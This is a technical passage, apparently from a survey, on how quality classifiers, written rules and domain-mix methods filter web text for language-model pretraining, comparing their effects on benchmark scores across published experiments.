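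Language-processing specialists sorted the documents into four classes: 863 of natural text, 449 of repetitive boilerplate, 499 of boilerplate that does not necessarily repeat, and 3,339 they were unsure about. The natural texts cover 360 languages, with at most six documents per language. Caswell and colleagues discarded the uncertain documents, 65% of the total, so the benchmark contains only clear cases. A method that does well on it may do much worse on the web at large.

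BREAD came with three metrics, called CRED (for character redundancy). Each first splits a document into overlapping sequences of *n* characters, known as *n*-grams. Let *N* be the total number of *n*-grams in the document, *U* the number of distinct *n*-grams, and *p*ᵢ the *i*-th most common *n*-gram's share of the total.

- The type-token ratio is *U* / *N*. Repetition lowers it.
- The frequency moment is Σ *g*(*p*ᵢ), where *g* is a function that gives extra weight to large shares. Squaring usually worked best. The moment is then Σ *p*ᵢ², the chance that two *n*-grams drawn at random from the document (with replacement) are the same.
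- The Zipf distance is Σ *d*(*q*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ), where *q*ᵢ is the share that the *i*-th most common *n*-gram would have in natural language and *d* is a measure of distance, usually the squared difference.

The Zipf distance is based on Zipf's law. Across human languages, the second most common word tends to occur about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Caswell and colleagues fitted a modified version of this frequency curve to character sequences.

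The string "buy now buy now buy now" has 23 characters and so contains 18 six-character sequences, but only eight different ones. Two of these ("buy no" and "uy now") occur three times, and the other six occur twice. The type-token ratio is 8/18, or 0.44, and the frequency moment is 2 × (3/18)² + 6 × (2/18)² = 0.13. "The cat slept by a fire" also has 23 characters, but its 18 sequences are all different. Its type-token ratio is therefore 1, and its frequency moment is 18 × (1/18)² = 0.056.

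Moments vary with length, so Caswell and colleagues divide each by the moment of a document of the same length in which nothing repeats. That gives 1 for the cat and about 2.3 for the advertisement. In a long natural text some sequences are bound to recur, so they also replace the number of sequences *N* with *N*α / (*N* + α) in the divisor, usually with α = 2,000. This barely affects a short string. If "buy now" appeared 100 times, the result would be about 71. (The strings here only show the arithmetic. Caswell and colleagues advise against using the metrics on single sentences.)

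The frequency moment and the Zipf distance both did about 5% better than the type-token ratio at separating natural text from repetitive boilerplate. The harder task also includes boilerplate that does not repeat. On that task, the type-token ratio reached an F1 of about 78% and the Zipf distance about 85%. Calling every document natural would score about 65%, given the class sizes. The Zipf distance does better on this task because some boilerplate, such as a list of part numbers, may never repeat itself but still have a distribution of characters unlike that of prose.

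The frequency moment was less dependable. With eight-character sequences it scored 87.9% on the harder task, above any single version of the Zipf distance. With five-character sequences it scored 86.2% on the documents used to tune it but only 66.9% on the test documents, barely better than labeling every document natural. Readable formulas can overfit too, and Caswell and colleagues had to narrow the range of settings they searched because their first choices did poorly on the test documents.

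These metrics work because the fault they detect shows up in the counts. Text that is ungrammatical, scrambled or toxic can still have an ordinary distribution of characters, and Caswell and colleagues say that their metrics will miss it. The experiments on Spanish and French suggest that removing the kind of noise these metrics detect accounts for much of what simple rules can contribute to training. Raters who decide whether a recipe would be useful to a language model are judging something much broader than the absence of noise, and DCLM's results give little reason to think that selecting for this broader quality improves benchmark scores.

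Learned filters may detect boilerplate just as well, or better, but BREAD's published results do not include any. Caswell and colleagues left out neural methods because they had objections to them and because good training data is scarce for many of the 360 languages. They also did not train language models on text filtered with CRED, so it is unknown how much the improvement from 78% to 85% would help in training.

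## How much of a classifier's benefit comes from changing the mix of domains

Learned filters raise benchmark scores even when they rank pages quite differently from human raters, and audits show that they also change the mix of domains. This change could explain the higher scores. If science pages help a model answer science questions, a filter that keeps more of them will raise the model's score, even if it chooses among science pages no better than chance. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Organize the Web* by training models on data that matched a filter's mix of domains but did not use the filter to choose pages within each domain.

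### Twenty-four topics and twenty-four formats

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns every page one of 24 topics, such as health or games, and one of 24 formats, such as personal blog or tutorial. They defined the categories, had Llama 3.1 models label about a million pages, and trained two 140-million-parameter classifiers to reproduce the labels. On pages where the largest Llama model was at least 75% confident, the classifiers matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time. A page's topic is a weak predictor of its format, so someone building a dataset can change the mix of one without changing the other much.

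They labeled the 200 billion tokens that remained from a pool of 1.6 trillion after filtering with written rules and deduplication. They then used FineWeb-Edu's classifier and, separately, DCLM's to select about the highest-scoring 15%, enough to train DCLM's "1B" model (which has 1.4 billion parameters) on 29 billion tokens. The table shows how each classifier changed the share of some topics and formats.

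| Topic or format | Share of pool | Share of FineWeb-Edu's selection | Share of DCLM's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
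| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier changes the mix of topics more than DCLM's does. DCLM's classifier leaves entertainment's share about the same as in the original pool. It also increases the share of more formats, including comment sections and fiction, than FineWeb-Edu's does.

### The filter's mix with randomly chosen pages

To separate the mix from the choice of pages, Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's domain shares and drew the pages at random. Science pages make up 15.8% of FineWeb-Edu's selection, for example, so they also make up 15.8% of the substitute, but they are random science pages from the pool. The researchers made one substitute that matched the filter's topics, one that matched its formats, and one that matched both. They then trained a model on each and tested it on nine tasks, including MMLU. The share of the filter's benefit that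 the mix recovers is

(score with the mix alone − score with no filter) / (score with the filter − score with no filter)

| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine tasks | Share of average gain recovered | Perplexity on pages from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages from the pool | 30.3 | 51.6 | | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's selection | 34.3 | 54.2 | | 14.7 |
| Its topics only | 32.5 | 52.4 | 29% | 12.6 |
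| Its formats only | 32.8 | 52.5 | 33% | 12.3 |
| Its topics and formats | 33.2 | 53.8 | 84% | 12.9 |
| DCLM's selection | 33.4 | 55.1 | | 14.0 |
| Its topics only | 31.5 | 51.8 | 9% | 12.2 |
| Its formats only | 31.4 | 52.0 | 16% | 12.2 |
| Its topics and formats | 32.0 | 52.8 | 35% | 12.5 |

On MMLU, the full mix recovers 73% of the gain for FineWeb-Edu and 56% for DCLM.

For FineWeb-Edu's classifier, then, random pages with the right mix of domains do almost as well as the pages it chose. This is the best evidence for Caswell and colleagues' second objection as it applies to training, although the rubric's criteria include school subjects. By contrast, almost two-thirds of the average gain from DCLM's classifier depends on which pages it picks within each domain. This fits the list of its strongest words, hardly any of which name a topic.

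The percentages are imprecise because they come from small gains in scores reported without margins of error. The 84%, for example, is 2.2 points out of 2.6. If the filter's score were 0.3 points too low and the mix's 0.3 points too high, the true share would be 66%. FineWeb-Edu's topics and formats also recover far more together than the sum of what they recover separately. This may be because particular combinations, such as knowledge articles about science, matter more than topic or format alone, or because some of the scores are off by a few tenths of a point.

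The average may also overstate how much of the benefit comes from the mix. FineWeb-Edu's classifier made the model worse at three of the nine tasks. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 56.0%. These losses reduce the average gain that the mix has to match. If random pages in the same mix avoid some of the losses, they will recover a large share of the average gain without giving the model as much knowledge as the classifier's pages do. The MMLU figure of 73% avoids this problem and is based on a larger gain.

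Wettig and colleagues also trained models on a fixed mix of domains, which they had tuned to benchmarks, and used classifiers to choose pages within each domain. Random pages in this mix gave an average score of 54.6, pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier 56.2, and pages chosen by DCLM's 56.1. Choosing pages with FineWeb-Edu's classifier thus raised the average by 1.6 points, compared with 0.4 points in the classifier's own mix. So how much the choice of pages helps depends on the mix, and the 84% isn't a fixed property of the classifier.

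### Formats that are partly judgments of quality

Some of WebOrganizer's formats are defined partly by quality, which makes it hard to separate changing the mix from choosing better pages. One format covers spam and ads, including keyword stuffing and pages with no apparent purpose, and another covers truncated pages. A knowledge article has to be objective and neutral in style and come from a moderated platform or a reputable source. When a filter removes spam, the benefit counts in the experiment as an effect of changing the mix, though most people would call it an improvement in quality.

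The junk formats probably don't matter much, because spam and truncated pages together make up only 3.1% of the pool and 1.1% of FineWeb-Edu's selection. Knowledge articles are a bigger concern. Their share more than quadruples, and part of that increase may reflect a preference for reliable prose. If so, the experiment overstates how much of the benefit comes from subject and genre alone.

The broad categories could have the opposite effect. Mathematics, engineering and environmental science all belong to one topic. If a filter keeps more mathematics within that topic, this counts as choosing better pages in the experiment, even though it is a finer change in the mix. With narrower domains, the mix alone might recover more of DCLM's gain. Wettig and colleagues also point out that their categories don't cover features such as misspellings and factual errors, which a classifier that scores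 individual pages might detect.

### What filtering does to the rest of the web

The perplexities in the table come from a held-out sample of the pool, so they measure how well each model predicts ordinary web pages. Both filters made the models much worse at this, and the substitute mixes made them only a little worse. On a logarithmic scale, FineWeb-Edu's mix accounts for about a third of the rise in perplexity from 12.1 to 14.7, and DCLM's mix accounts for about a fifth of the rise from 12.1 to 14.0.

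Most of the change in the text therefore happens within domains, but for FineWeb-Edu this part of the change produces only about a sixth of the average benchmark gain. The classifier seems to select strongly for something within each domain that does little for these nine tasks. Style is a plausible candidate, since rewriting pages to resemble Wikipedia raised their classifier scores in every domain that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tried.

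Higher perplexity on the pool may be acceptable, because the held-out pages include product lists and spam, which few builders want a model to predict well. But the sample also includes blogs, reviews and conversations, and a single perplexity figure doesn't show which kinds of page the model has become worse at predicting. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that a classifier's preference for some domains becomes a problem if the model is meant for work in a domain the classifier scores low.

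### Stricter filtering and the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues instead looked for the source of the benefit by varying how much text a filter keeps. They trained 350-million-parameter models on text from RedPajama-V2, a public web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. They built a separate classifier for each of five reference sets: OpenOrca, KnowledgePile, DCLM's combination of instructions and Reddit explanations, OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages), and ARC-Easy (grade-school science questions). ARC-Easy was also their main test. Even the strictest filter left enough text to train each model without repeating a page.

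Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filters became stricter. The exception was OpenWebMath, where the strictest filtering lowered accuracy, probably because the remaining pages were too specialized. The best filter used ARC-Easy itself as the reference set, so it selected pages resembling the test.

The researchers also measured each model's loss on the reference set (loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better). If a model had learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, this loss would be

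loss on the reference set = H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ kept text)

H is the entropy of the reference set, which doesn't depend on what the filter keeps. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the kept text has the same distribution as the reference set and grows as the two distributions become less similar. If filters worked by collecting text like the reference set, stricter filtering should steadily lower this loss. It did so only for ARC-Easy. For the other four, the loss fell and then rose, while accuracy generally kept improving.

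The likelihood ratio explains the rise in loss, because a strict cut-off excludes even good reference text if it is of a kind common on the web. To check this, the researchers sorted KnowledgePile's documents by classifier score into ten equal groups. As filtering became stricter, the filtered text came to resemble only the highest-scoring end of the reference set, so loss fell steadily on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. Averaging over all ten groups gives the U-shaped curve.

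The higher a group's scores, the closer its average embedding was to that of the ARC-Easy test. Nait Saada and colleagues then further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on KnowledgePile. Training on the highest-scoring tenth improved its accuracy on ARC-Easy, while the same amount of training on the whole collection did not.

Matching the reference set more closely didn't help either when that set was OpenOrca. CRISP, the importance-sampling method based on clusters, used 4,096 clusters and produced models that predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selection, but they did worse on the benchmark. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, models that predicted it better also did better on the benchmark. The mix of domains a filter selects can therefore be more useful than the mix in its reference set, unless the reference set is also the test.

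In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues filtered the web twice. They first used a classifier with OpenOrca as its reference set to select the top 20% of the pool. They then trained a second classifier with that 20% as its reference set and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. They conclude that filtered text can be better for training than the reference set itself, even when the reference set is large enough to train on.

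The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The large reference set was filtered web text, not a hand-picked collection. The comparison also combines two changes, a second round of filtering and a much stricter cut. Stricter cuts had already improved accuracy in a single pass, so the 3.7 points may come from keeping 1% instead of 20%. Comparing the result with the top 1% under the first classifier would show what the second round adds.

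### Data-conditioning

Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether classifier scores measure quality in a sense that doesn't depend on benchmarks. They define a property called data-conditioning. Let L(A, B) be the loss on text B of a model that trained on a fixed number of tokens from A. Then A is better conditioned than B if

L(A, B) ≤ L(B, B)

In words, a model trained on A predicts B at least as well as a model trained on B. With unlimited text and perfect training, a model trained on B would have the lowest possible loss on B, so training on A could at best match it. Training on A can give a lower loss only because real training is limited and models learn faster from some text. If it does, a builder with enough of A has no reason to train on B, even to get a model that predicts B well.

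They first tried this on text whose quality they controlled by shuffling the tokens of some web documents. The share of shuffled documents ranged from none to all. They trained a model on each mixture and tested it on the others. A model trained on a cleaner mixture usually had lower loss on a dirtier one than the model trained on that dirtier mixture. The main exception was text with no shuffling at all. When they repeated the experiment with models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, they found much the same pattern, although the advantage of cleaner text narrowed with more training.

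They then repeated the experiment with text that a classifier had filtered to different degrees, using OpenOrca as the reference set. This time, a model trained on higher-scoring text did not generally predict lower-scoring text better than a model trained on the lower-scoring text itself.

The likely reason is that low-scoring text contains learnable patterns that are mostly missing from good text, while shuffled text contains almost none. The word order in a shuffled document is random, so a model can't learn anything from it. A model can learn the patterns that remain, such as which words tend to occur together, as well or better from intact documents. It needs to see a few shuffled documents only to learn that they exist, which would explain the exception. Low-scoring web pages, such as product pages, match reports and forum arguments, follow conventions that a model can learn from them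 but mostly can't learn from encyclopedic explanations.

Wettig and colleagues report perplexities that amount to the same test with a larger model and the two filters that builders actually use. On pages from the pool, the models trained on the two filtered datasets had perplexities of 14.7 and 14.0, which is worse than the 12.1 of the model trained on the pool itself, so neither filtered dataset is better conditioned than the pool.

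Failing this test shows that the scores don't simply rank text from noisy to clean, but high-scoring pages could still be better than low-scoring ones. Even a collection of excellent essays would probably fail, because essays teach a model little about the wording of product pages. Nait Saada and colleagues reach a conclusion close to the domain objection. They argue that the scores seem to track similarity of style or domain, and that filtering is best seen as a way of aligning training text with the tests.

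### Removing bad text or changing the subject

Nait Saada and colleagues also offer a more favorable explanation, that filters work more by removing bad text than by finding text like the reference set. The web pool is very noisy, so reference documents that resemble it are probably the worse ones, and a classifier that gives them low scores also cleans up the reference set. The researchers recommend using filters to remove bad data at scale rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset.

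Removing junk seems to explain only part of the benefit. When Longpre and colleagues filtered C4, dropping the worst 9% of pages helped more on average than any stricter cut. But if removing junk were the whole explanation, the benefit should level off once the junk was gone, and in Nait Saada and colleagues' own experiments, accuracy generally kept rising as the filters became stricter. Both classifiers also improved the models in Wettig and colleagues' experiments, even though the pool had already passed written rules and deduplication, and only a few percent of it had a format that marks it as junk.

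A change in the mix of domains explains these later gains more easily, at least for FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Once the obvious junk is gone, a stricter filter can still raise scores by replacing entertainment with science. The gains from DCLM's classifier are harder to explain. Most of its average benefit comes from which pages it selects within each domain, and it could be dropping bad pages or keeping pages that read like answers to exam questions. Comparing the effect of dropping only the lowest-scoring tenth of each domain with that of keeping only the highest-scoring tenth would help separate these two explanations.

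### Setting the mix directly

Developers can produce a particular mix of domains without a quality classifier. Wettig and colleagues used a method called RegMix to search for a good mix. For topics, they trained 512 small models of 50 million parameters, each on a different random mix, and fitted a regression to predict benchmark loss from the topic shares. They then searched for the mix with the lowest predicted loss. They did the same for formats and multiplied the two sets of shares.

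The best mix depended heavily on the benchmark. The mix the search found for MMLU was 26.3% science and technology. The one for HellaSwag was only 2.3% science, with 16.5% pages about homes and hobbies and 20.2% tutorials. FineWeb-Edu's classifier tends to favor a mix similar to the MMLU one, which helps explain why it raises MMLU scores and lowers HellaSwag scores.

Random pages drawn to match a compromise between the two mixes gave an average of 54.6, slightly above the 54.2 of FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Wettig and colleagues did better by combining the methods, using the mix to set how many tokens to take from each domain and the classifier to choose the pages. This raised the average from 54.2 to 56.2 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from 55.1 to 56.1 for DCLM's. They had tuned the mix on training and validation questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, so the scores on those two benchmarks could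 overstate the method's benefit. On the other seven tasks, the average gain was 1.6 points for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and about 0.7 for DCLM's.

The Olmo 3 team adopted this division of labor on a larger scale. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the search method in *Olmix*. They developed it on web text that DCLM's classifier had already filtered, which they divided into WebOrganizer's 24 topics. In a later experiment with 64 domains, including sources other than web pages, their best mix improved results by 12% over sampling each domain in proportion to its size, and it matched the proportional mix's final performance in about a third of the training steps. So quality filtering alone hadn't produced the best mix of domains.

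Within each topic, Olmo 3 replaces the usual cut-off with a curve that sets how many times a page appears in the training text, depending on its quality score. One example curve discards the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times, with the rest in between. The area under the curve equals the average number of times a page appears, so if the chosen mix calls for twice as much science text as the pool contains, the science curve must have an area of 2. Olmo 3 never repeats a page more than seven times, which limits how much a scarce topic can grow.

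A high score also doesn't guarantee the most useful mix of pages. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, divided a private web corpus into 200 quality levels, using a three-classifier ensemble like Nemotron-CC's. They had a language model label how quickly each page goes out of date. They then kept only the "completely evergreen" pages from levels 191 to 199, such as how-to guides and explanations of scientific laws. Models trained on these pages did better on reasoning and coding than models trained on everything in level 200, the highest level.

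The timeliness label partly reflects a page's format. News and editorials make up 88.9% of the most time-sensitive pages, and reference and educational pages make up 84.3% of the evergreen ones. Keeping evergreen pages therefore changes the mix much as a format filter would, and the experiment doesn't show whether timeliness matters among pages of the same format. Varshney and colleagues also found that keeping only pages that aren't tied to any culture or place improved reasoning and coding but slightly lowered MMLU scores, which they attribute to lost coverage of subjects such as law and regional history.

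### Balancing the labels as well

Developers can also account for domain earlier, when they choose a classifier's training examples. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The usual Gopher-style rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in the final technical collections, so the developers first separated mathematics, code and other technical pages from the rest of the web and gave each group its own filters. They used no quality classifier for mathematics.

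For the remaining English pages, they trained a new quality classifier. They sampled several hundred thousand pages across formats, topics and an older classifier's scores, oversampling rare formats, and had a language model judge each page. This sample contains both good and bad examples of many kinds of page. The kind of page is therefore less useful as a shortcut for this classifier than for DCLM's, whose positive and negative examples come from different sources.

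| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Beam's labels, fastText | Beam's labels, in-house model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages (ROC-AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked difficult pages (ROC-AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages (rank correlation) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier did little better than chance on the hand-picked pages, which include well-written documents about taboo subjects. The most informative comparison is between the two fastText columns, because both classifiers are of the same simple kind and most of the difference between them presumably comes from the training examples. But the tests favor Beam's classifiers. Reflection AI's own judge, which those classifiers had learned to imitate, labeled the ordinary web pages, and another Reflection AI language model produced the ranking.

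The developers therefore relied more on training experiments. They used each classifier to sort the same English pages into quality tiers, repeated the higher tiers more often on a fixed schedule, and trained a series of models. With DCLM's classifier, a model would have needed 1.35 times as much compute to reach the same loss on general web text. This measure may favor a classifier that preserves variety, since Wettig and colleagues found that DCLM's filter makes models worse at predicting ordinary pages. The mix of domains also varied with the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better pages within each domain.

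The best cut-off also changed with the size of the model. When the developers divided the English pages into twenty tiers and sampled evenly from the best ones, the smallest models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six. The developers kept nine tiers for Beam, or 45% of the web tokens, because its training run was much longer than any of the experiments. Small models trained on small selections, like those of Nait Saada and colleagues and Wettig and colleagues, may therefore make strict filtering look better than it is for a large model.

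## Rules, classifiers or no filter: what trained models show

A long training run may need more text than a strict classifier keeps. A builder can instead filter with written rules, which usually keep more, or train on the whole crawl. Researchers have trained models on all three kinds of data, and the best kind depends on how much text and compute the builder has.

### The evidence for written rules

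*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* presented the strongest argument in 2023 that rules were enough. Models trained on its web text, which was prepared without a quality classifier, outperformed models trained on curated collections. The researchers also trained models of about one and three billion parameters on raw, filtered and deduplicated versions of their text. When they applied filtering rules to other corpora, the gains were "not systematic".

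Li and colleagues later trained 7-billion-parameter models on four public corpora that rely mainly on rules. On CORE, their average over 22 tasks, RefinedWeb scored 36.9, RedPajama 35.3, Dolma 35.0 and C4 34.2. RefinedWeb's lead may have little to do with its rules, because it used text extracted directly from the HTML, while the other three used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. In a separate test with smaller models and the same rules throughout, switching from the supplied text to a better extraction raised CORE from 20.7 to 24.1, a larger difference than RefinedWeb's lead over any of the three.

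Soldaini and colleagues tested filtering rules separately and in combination. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on up to 150 billion tokens and evaluated them on eight tasks. The Gopher rules marked 15.2% of the characters for removal, and C4's rule against paragraphs that don't end in punctuation marked 22.7%. The punctuation rule alone produced a better model than either the full set of Gopher rules or the full set of C4 rules. The best model came from combining the punctuation rule with the Gopher rules.

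Penedo and colleagues also tested C4's rules and made nearly the opposite choice. The punctuation rule again gave the largest gain of any single rule, this time on HellaSwag, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The rest of C4's rules together removed about 7% and gave a slightly better model than the punctuation rule did, so they kept those and left the punctuation rule out. Their own three rules, including a milder one about punctuation, removed a further 22% and raised the average score by about 1%. Anyone can read these rules and see which pages they remove, but their effect on a model is no easier to predict than a classifier's.

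Soldaini and colleagues also checked whether rules and a trained model reject the same text. They had processed their crawl data with CCNet, a pipeline that sorts documents into three groups by their perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia. The most Wikipedia-like group held 21.9% of the text, the middle group 28.5% and the least Wikipedia-like group 49.6%. To their surprise, applying the rules left these shares unchanged. The rules must therefore have removed about the same proportion of each group. If they had mainly removed text that the perplexity model also scores badly, the last group's share would have shrunk.

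Rules and perplexity therefore catch different things, and a builder who uses one has reason to consider the other. Li, Zhou and colleagues note, for example, that rules cannot reliably detect incoherent stories or contradictory arguments. But the unchanged shares don't show that both filters detect something useful, because they would also be unchanged if resemblance to Wikipedia had nothing to do with quality.

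### Learned filters on a shared pool

DCLM made the first large comparison of learned filters on the same text. Li and colleagues first applied RefinedWeb's rules to that text, so their experiment measures what a learned filter adds to rules, not whether it can replace them. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the text each filter selected.

| Filter applied after the rules | CORE |
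|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Keep the 20% of pages that links most often lead to (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Remove pages with similar content (SemDedup) | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | 28.6 |
| Perplexity under a small language model | 29.0 |
| How often a small language model's top guesses include the next word | 29.2 |
| DCLM's fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Three of the seven methods lowered the score, including a linear classifier on embeddings, the same general design as FineWeb-Edu's. Li and colleagues could not measure how much scores vary between repeated runs, so a difference of 0.3 points may be due to chance. The fastText classifier's difference of 2.7 points is less likely to be.

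The choice of reference set mattered even more. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 on CORE when its training data was filtered by the fastText classifier with instructions and Reddit explanations as the reference set. The score was 37.5 with a mixture like GPT-3's, 35.7 with Wikipedia and 34.7 with pages linked from Reddit. The last two are below the 36.9 scored by a model of the same size trained on the RefinedWeb corpus, which was built without a quality classifier. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues filtered their own reproduction of RefinedWeb, but it suggests that filtering with a classifier that has the wrong reference set can produce a worse model than using no classifier.

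Their experiments also had enough data for strict filtering. At this size, the pool held 7.85 trillion tokens and the model trained on 138 billion, so a filter could discard 98% of the pool without repeating any text in training. Under these conditions, keeping the top 10% of documents gave a higher score than keeping 15% (39.8) or 20% (38.7).

### Which benchmarks rise and which fall

FineWeb-Edu's gains were largest on tests of school knowledge. Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each. Training on FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, instead of FineWeb itself raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. A similar score took 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next-best public corpus on this test.

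The gains on knowledge tests came with losses on others such as HellaSwag, and Penedo and colleagues chose their threshold of 3 as a compromise. Results from Su and colleagues show the size of this trade-off. They compared FineWeb-Edu with a version that has a lower threshold and about four times as much text, training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the corpus under test.

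| Benchmark | Lower threshold | FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday concepts) | 25.5 | 30.0 | +4.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44.7 | 48.0 | +3.3 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 71.9 | 73.6 | +1.7 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 36.8 | 38.0 | +1.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 44.4 | +0.6 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 42.4 | 42.9 | +0.5 |
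| Social IQA (social situations) | 45.2 | 43.5 | −1.7 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.0 | 64.6 | −2.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 79.5 | 76.4 | −3.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 75.4 | 70.7 | −4.7 |

Both models average 53.2. The stricter threshold improved results on school science, which ARC tests, but worsened them on most kinds of everyday reasoning, including HellaSwag, so a builder who used only one of these benchmarks would choose a threshold based on which one it was. Some of the losses may come from repetition. FineWeb-Edu contains only about 0.2 trillion tokens after near-copies are removed, compared with 1.1 trillion for the looser version, so its model must have been trained on many passages several times.

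Comparing finished corpora can also make a classifier look better than it is, because the results also depend on how the text was extracted and deduplicated. In the same experiment, the model trained on DCLM's corpus scored 53.4 on MMLU, 10.5 points more than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. But when Su and colleagues ran the two classifiers over the same crawled text and trained equally large models on what each selected, the MMLU scores were 56.0 with DCLM's classifier and 55.4 with FineWeb-Edu's. Most of the gap between the two corpora therefore seems to come from something other than the classifiers.

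### Rules that remove good pages

Su and colleagues questioned rules because they wanted enough distinct text for a training run of 15 trillion tokens, and they had to replace every good page that a rule removed with a repeated one. In thirteen Common Crawl snapshots, their pipeline of rules and a perplexity filter removed 23 billion of the 127 billion tokens of high-quality text, or 18.1%.

"High-quality" here means a score of at least 3 from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, so the count shows only that the two filters give conflicting results. To find out which filter gave better training data, Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens with the pipeline on, off, or off only for pages scoring at least 3.

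| Where the rules apply | MMLU | Average of eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| No pages | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| Only pages with low classifier scores | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Exempting high-scoring pages from the rules raised MMLU by 3.4 points and left scores on the other tasks about the same. This supports trusting the classifier over the rules on those pages, at least for builders who care about MMLU. The gain is less certain than it looks, because MMLU also moved by 1.3 points when Su and colleagues kept the rules on and changed only the text extractor. They adopted the exemption mainly because it kept more text without visibly lowering scores.

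Rules may thus hurt a model when text is scarce even if they do no harm when it is plentiful, and the same should be true of classifiers. Su and colleagues also loosened their classifier filtering. By giving each page the highest of three classifiers' scores, they could treat 25% of their tokens as high-quality, compared with 8% under FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone. The average benchmark score was 59.4 with the larger selection and 59.0 with the smaller one.

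### Filtering too strictly

A filter can be too strict even when text is plentiful. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, imitated GPT-3's filter with a fastText classifier whose reference set was pages linked from Reddit. At the settings Gao tried, the classifier discarded 41% to 93% of Common Crawl. Gao used more raw text for the stricter settings so that every training set held 40 gigabytes. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set.

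Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter discarded more data. On almost every task, the strictest filter did not produce the best model. Accuracy on several tasks stayed near chance or was noisy, but on most tasks with a clear pattern it peaked, at different levels of filtering for different tasks. OpenAI had discarded about 98.7% of its crawl data for GPT-3, well beyond the range Gao tested.

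Gao explained the fall by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The specific version is regressional: a score is partly quality and partly error, so choosing the highest scores also selects the largest errors in a page's favor. In the simplest case, quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances *V*q and *V*e. The expected quality of a page with score *s* is then

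expected quality = *s* × *V*q / ( *V*q + *V*e )

In this case, expected quality still rises with the score, but more slowly than the score does. The simple version therefore predicts diminishing returns, not a fall. A fall requires another cause, such as a few pages with extreme errors or the loss of a property of the whole collection, such as variety.

Gao's next experiment supports the idea that filtering reduces variety. Gao trained a second classifier to tell books from pages linked from Reddit and used it to measure the share of book-like text in each filtered training set. That share stayed about level until the filter was discarding 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling biomedical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. A filter that selected good writing in general should have raised the book-like share, since junk does not resemble books. The likelihood ratio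 predicts these losses for good text of a kind that is rare in the reference set.

The peak is not at the same place for every filter, and Gao did not expect it to be. DCLM's classifier was still improving models when it kept only the top 10% of documents. Su and colleagues tested text from twenty score levels by adding it late in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. The top level was far better than the rest, but levels 12 to 18 hardly differed, so such scores can pick out the best text without usefully ranking the middle of the pool.

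The best cut-off may also loosen as training runs grow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and found that the best share to keep, in percent, was about

0.006 × *C*^0.14

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The formula gives a share of 10% at 10²³ operations. On the Nemotron-CC corpus the exponent was 0.25 and the predicted share 30%. With ten times as much computing, a builder should therefore keep about 1.4 times as much of one pool and 1.8 times as much of the other.

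Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect the other result depends on extrapolation. In Reflection AI's experiments for Beam, larger models did best with more quality tiers, which is consistent with the formula.

### Training on the whole pool

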